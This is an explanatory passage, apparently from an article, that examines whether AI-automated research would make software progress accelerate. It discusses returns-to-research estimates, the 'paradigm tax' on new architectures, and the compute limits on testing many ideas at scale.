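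Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, better AI adds enough research effort to make each improvement come sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each one takes longer. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

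Most of those estimates credit researchers with all past software progress, including gains that appeared only because training runs grew. Forethought gives an example in which software would have improved half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve the estimate of r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, and eliminate the predicted acceleration. Anson Ho agrees that this makes runaway progress less likely, although a faster measured rate of software progress pushes the estimate back up. Ho still gives perhaps a 15% chance that automated research would improve software efficiency by five orders of magnitude in one year, four times the total for the illustrative year.

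AI systems that do research would probably speed up refinements first. Testing a new learning rate or a new way of filtering text takes many similar experiments with clear results, which suits them because they can run thousands of trials in parallel. AI agents have already set a few speedrun records this way.

New designs face an extra obstacle that Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because they have learned from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. An AI that invented a replacement would have almost no material about it to learn from. Current models need many varied examples to master an idea, so adding one good paper to the training data wouldn't be enough.

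An AI company could generate those examples artificially or develop models that learn from fewer of them, but both take time and compute. It could also avoid unfamiliar designs and keep improving the Transformer. That would be easier in the short run, but the company might miss the best ideas. Forethought expects the tax to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because better learning methods would eventually remove the problem.

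Compute is a harder limit to overcome. Researchers can reuse the same text for every experiment, but each run takes up chips. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". AI can propose ideas much faster than a company can build data centers to test them.

Suppose a lab has 10^25 FLOP for experiments. It could test 100 ideas at 10^23 FLOP each. If automated researchers proposed 1,000 equally promising ideas, testing them all would leave only 10^22 FLOP for each. That may be enough to test a refinement whose gain is the same at every scale, but it would miss the advantage of a design that outperforms existing ones only above 10^22 FLOP. With a fixed supply of chips, automation could therefore speed up refinements considerably while making it easier to overlook a new architecture as important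 as the Transformer.

Better researchers could get around part of this by using small runs to predict how steeply a design's error curve will fall, but a modest mistake in the estimated slope can make the forecast wrong by a large factor.
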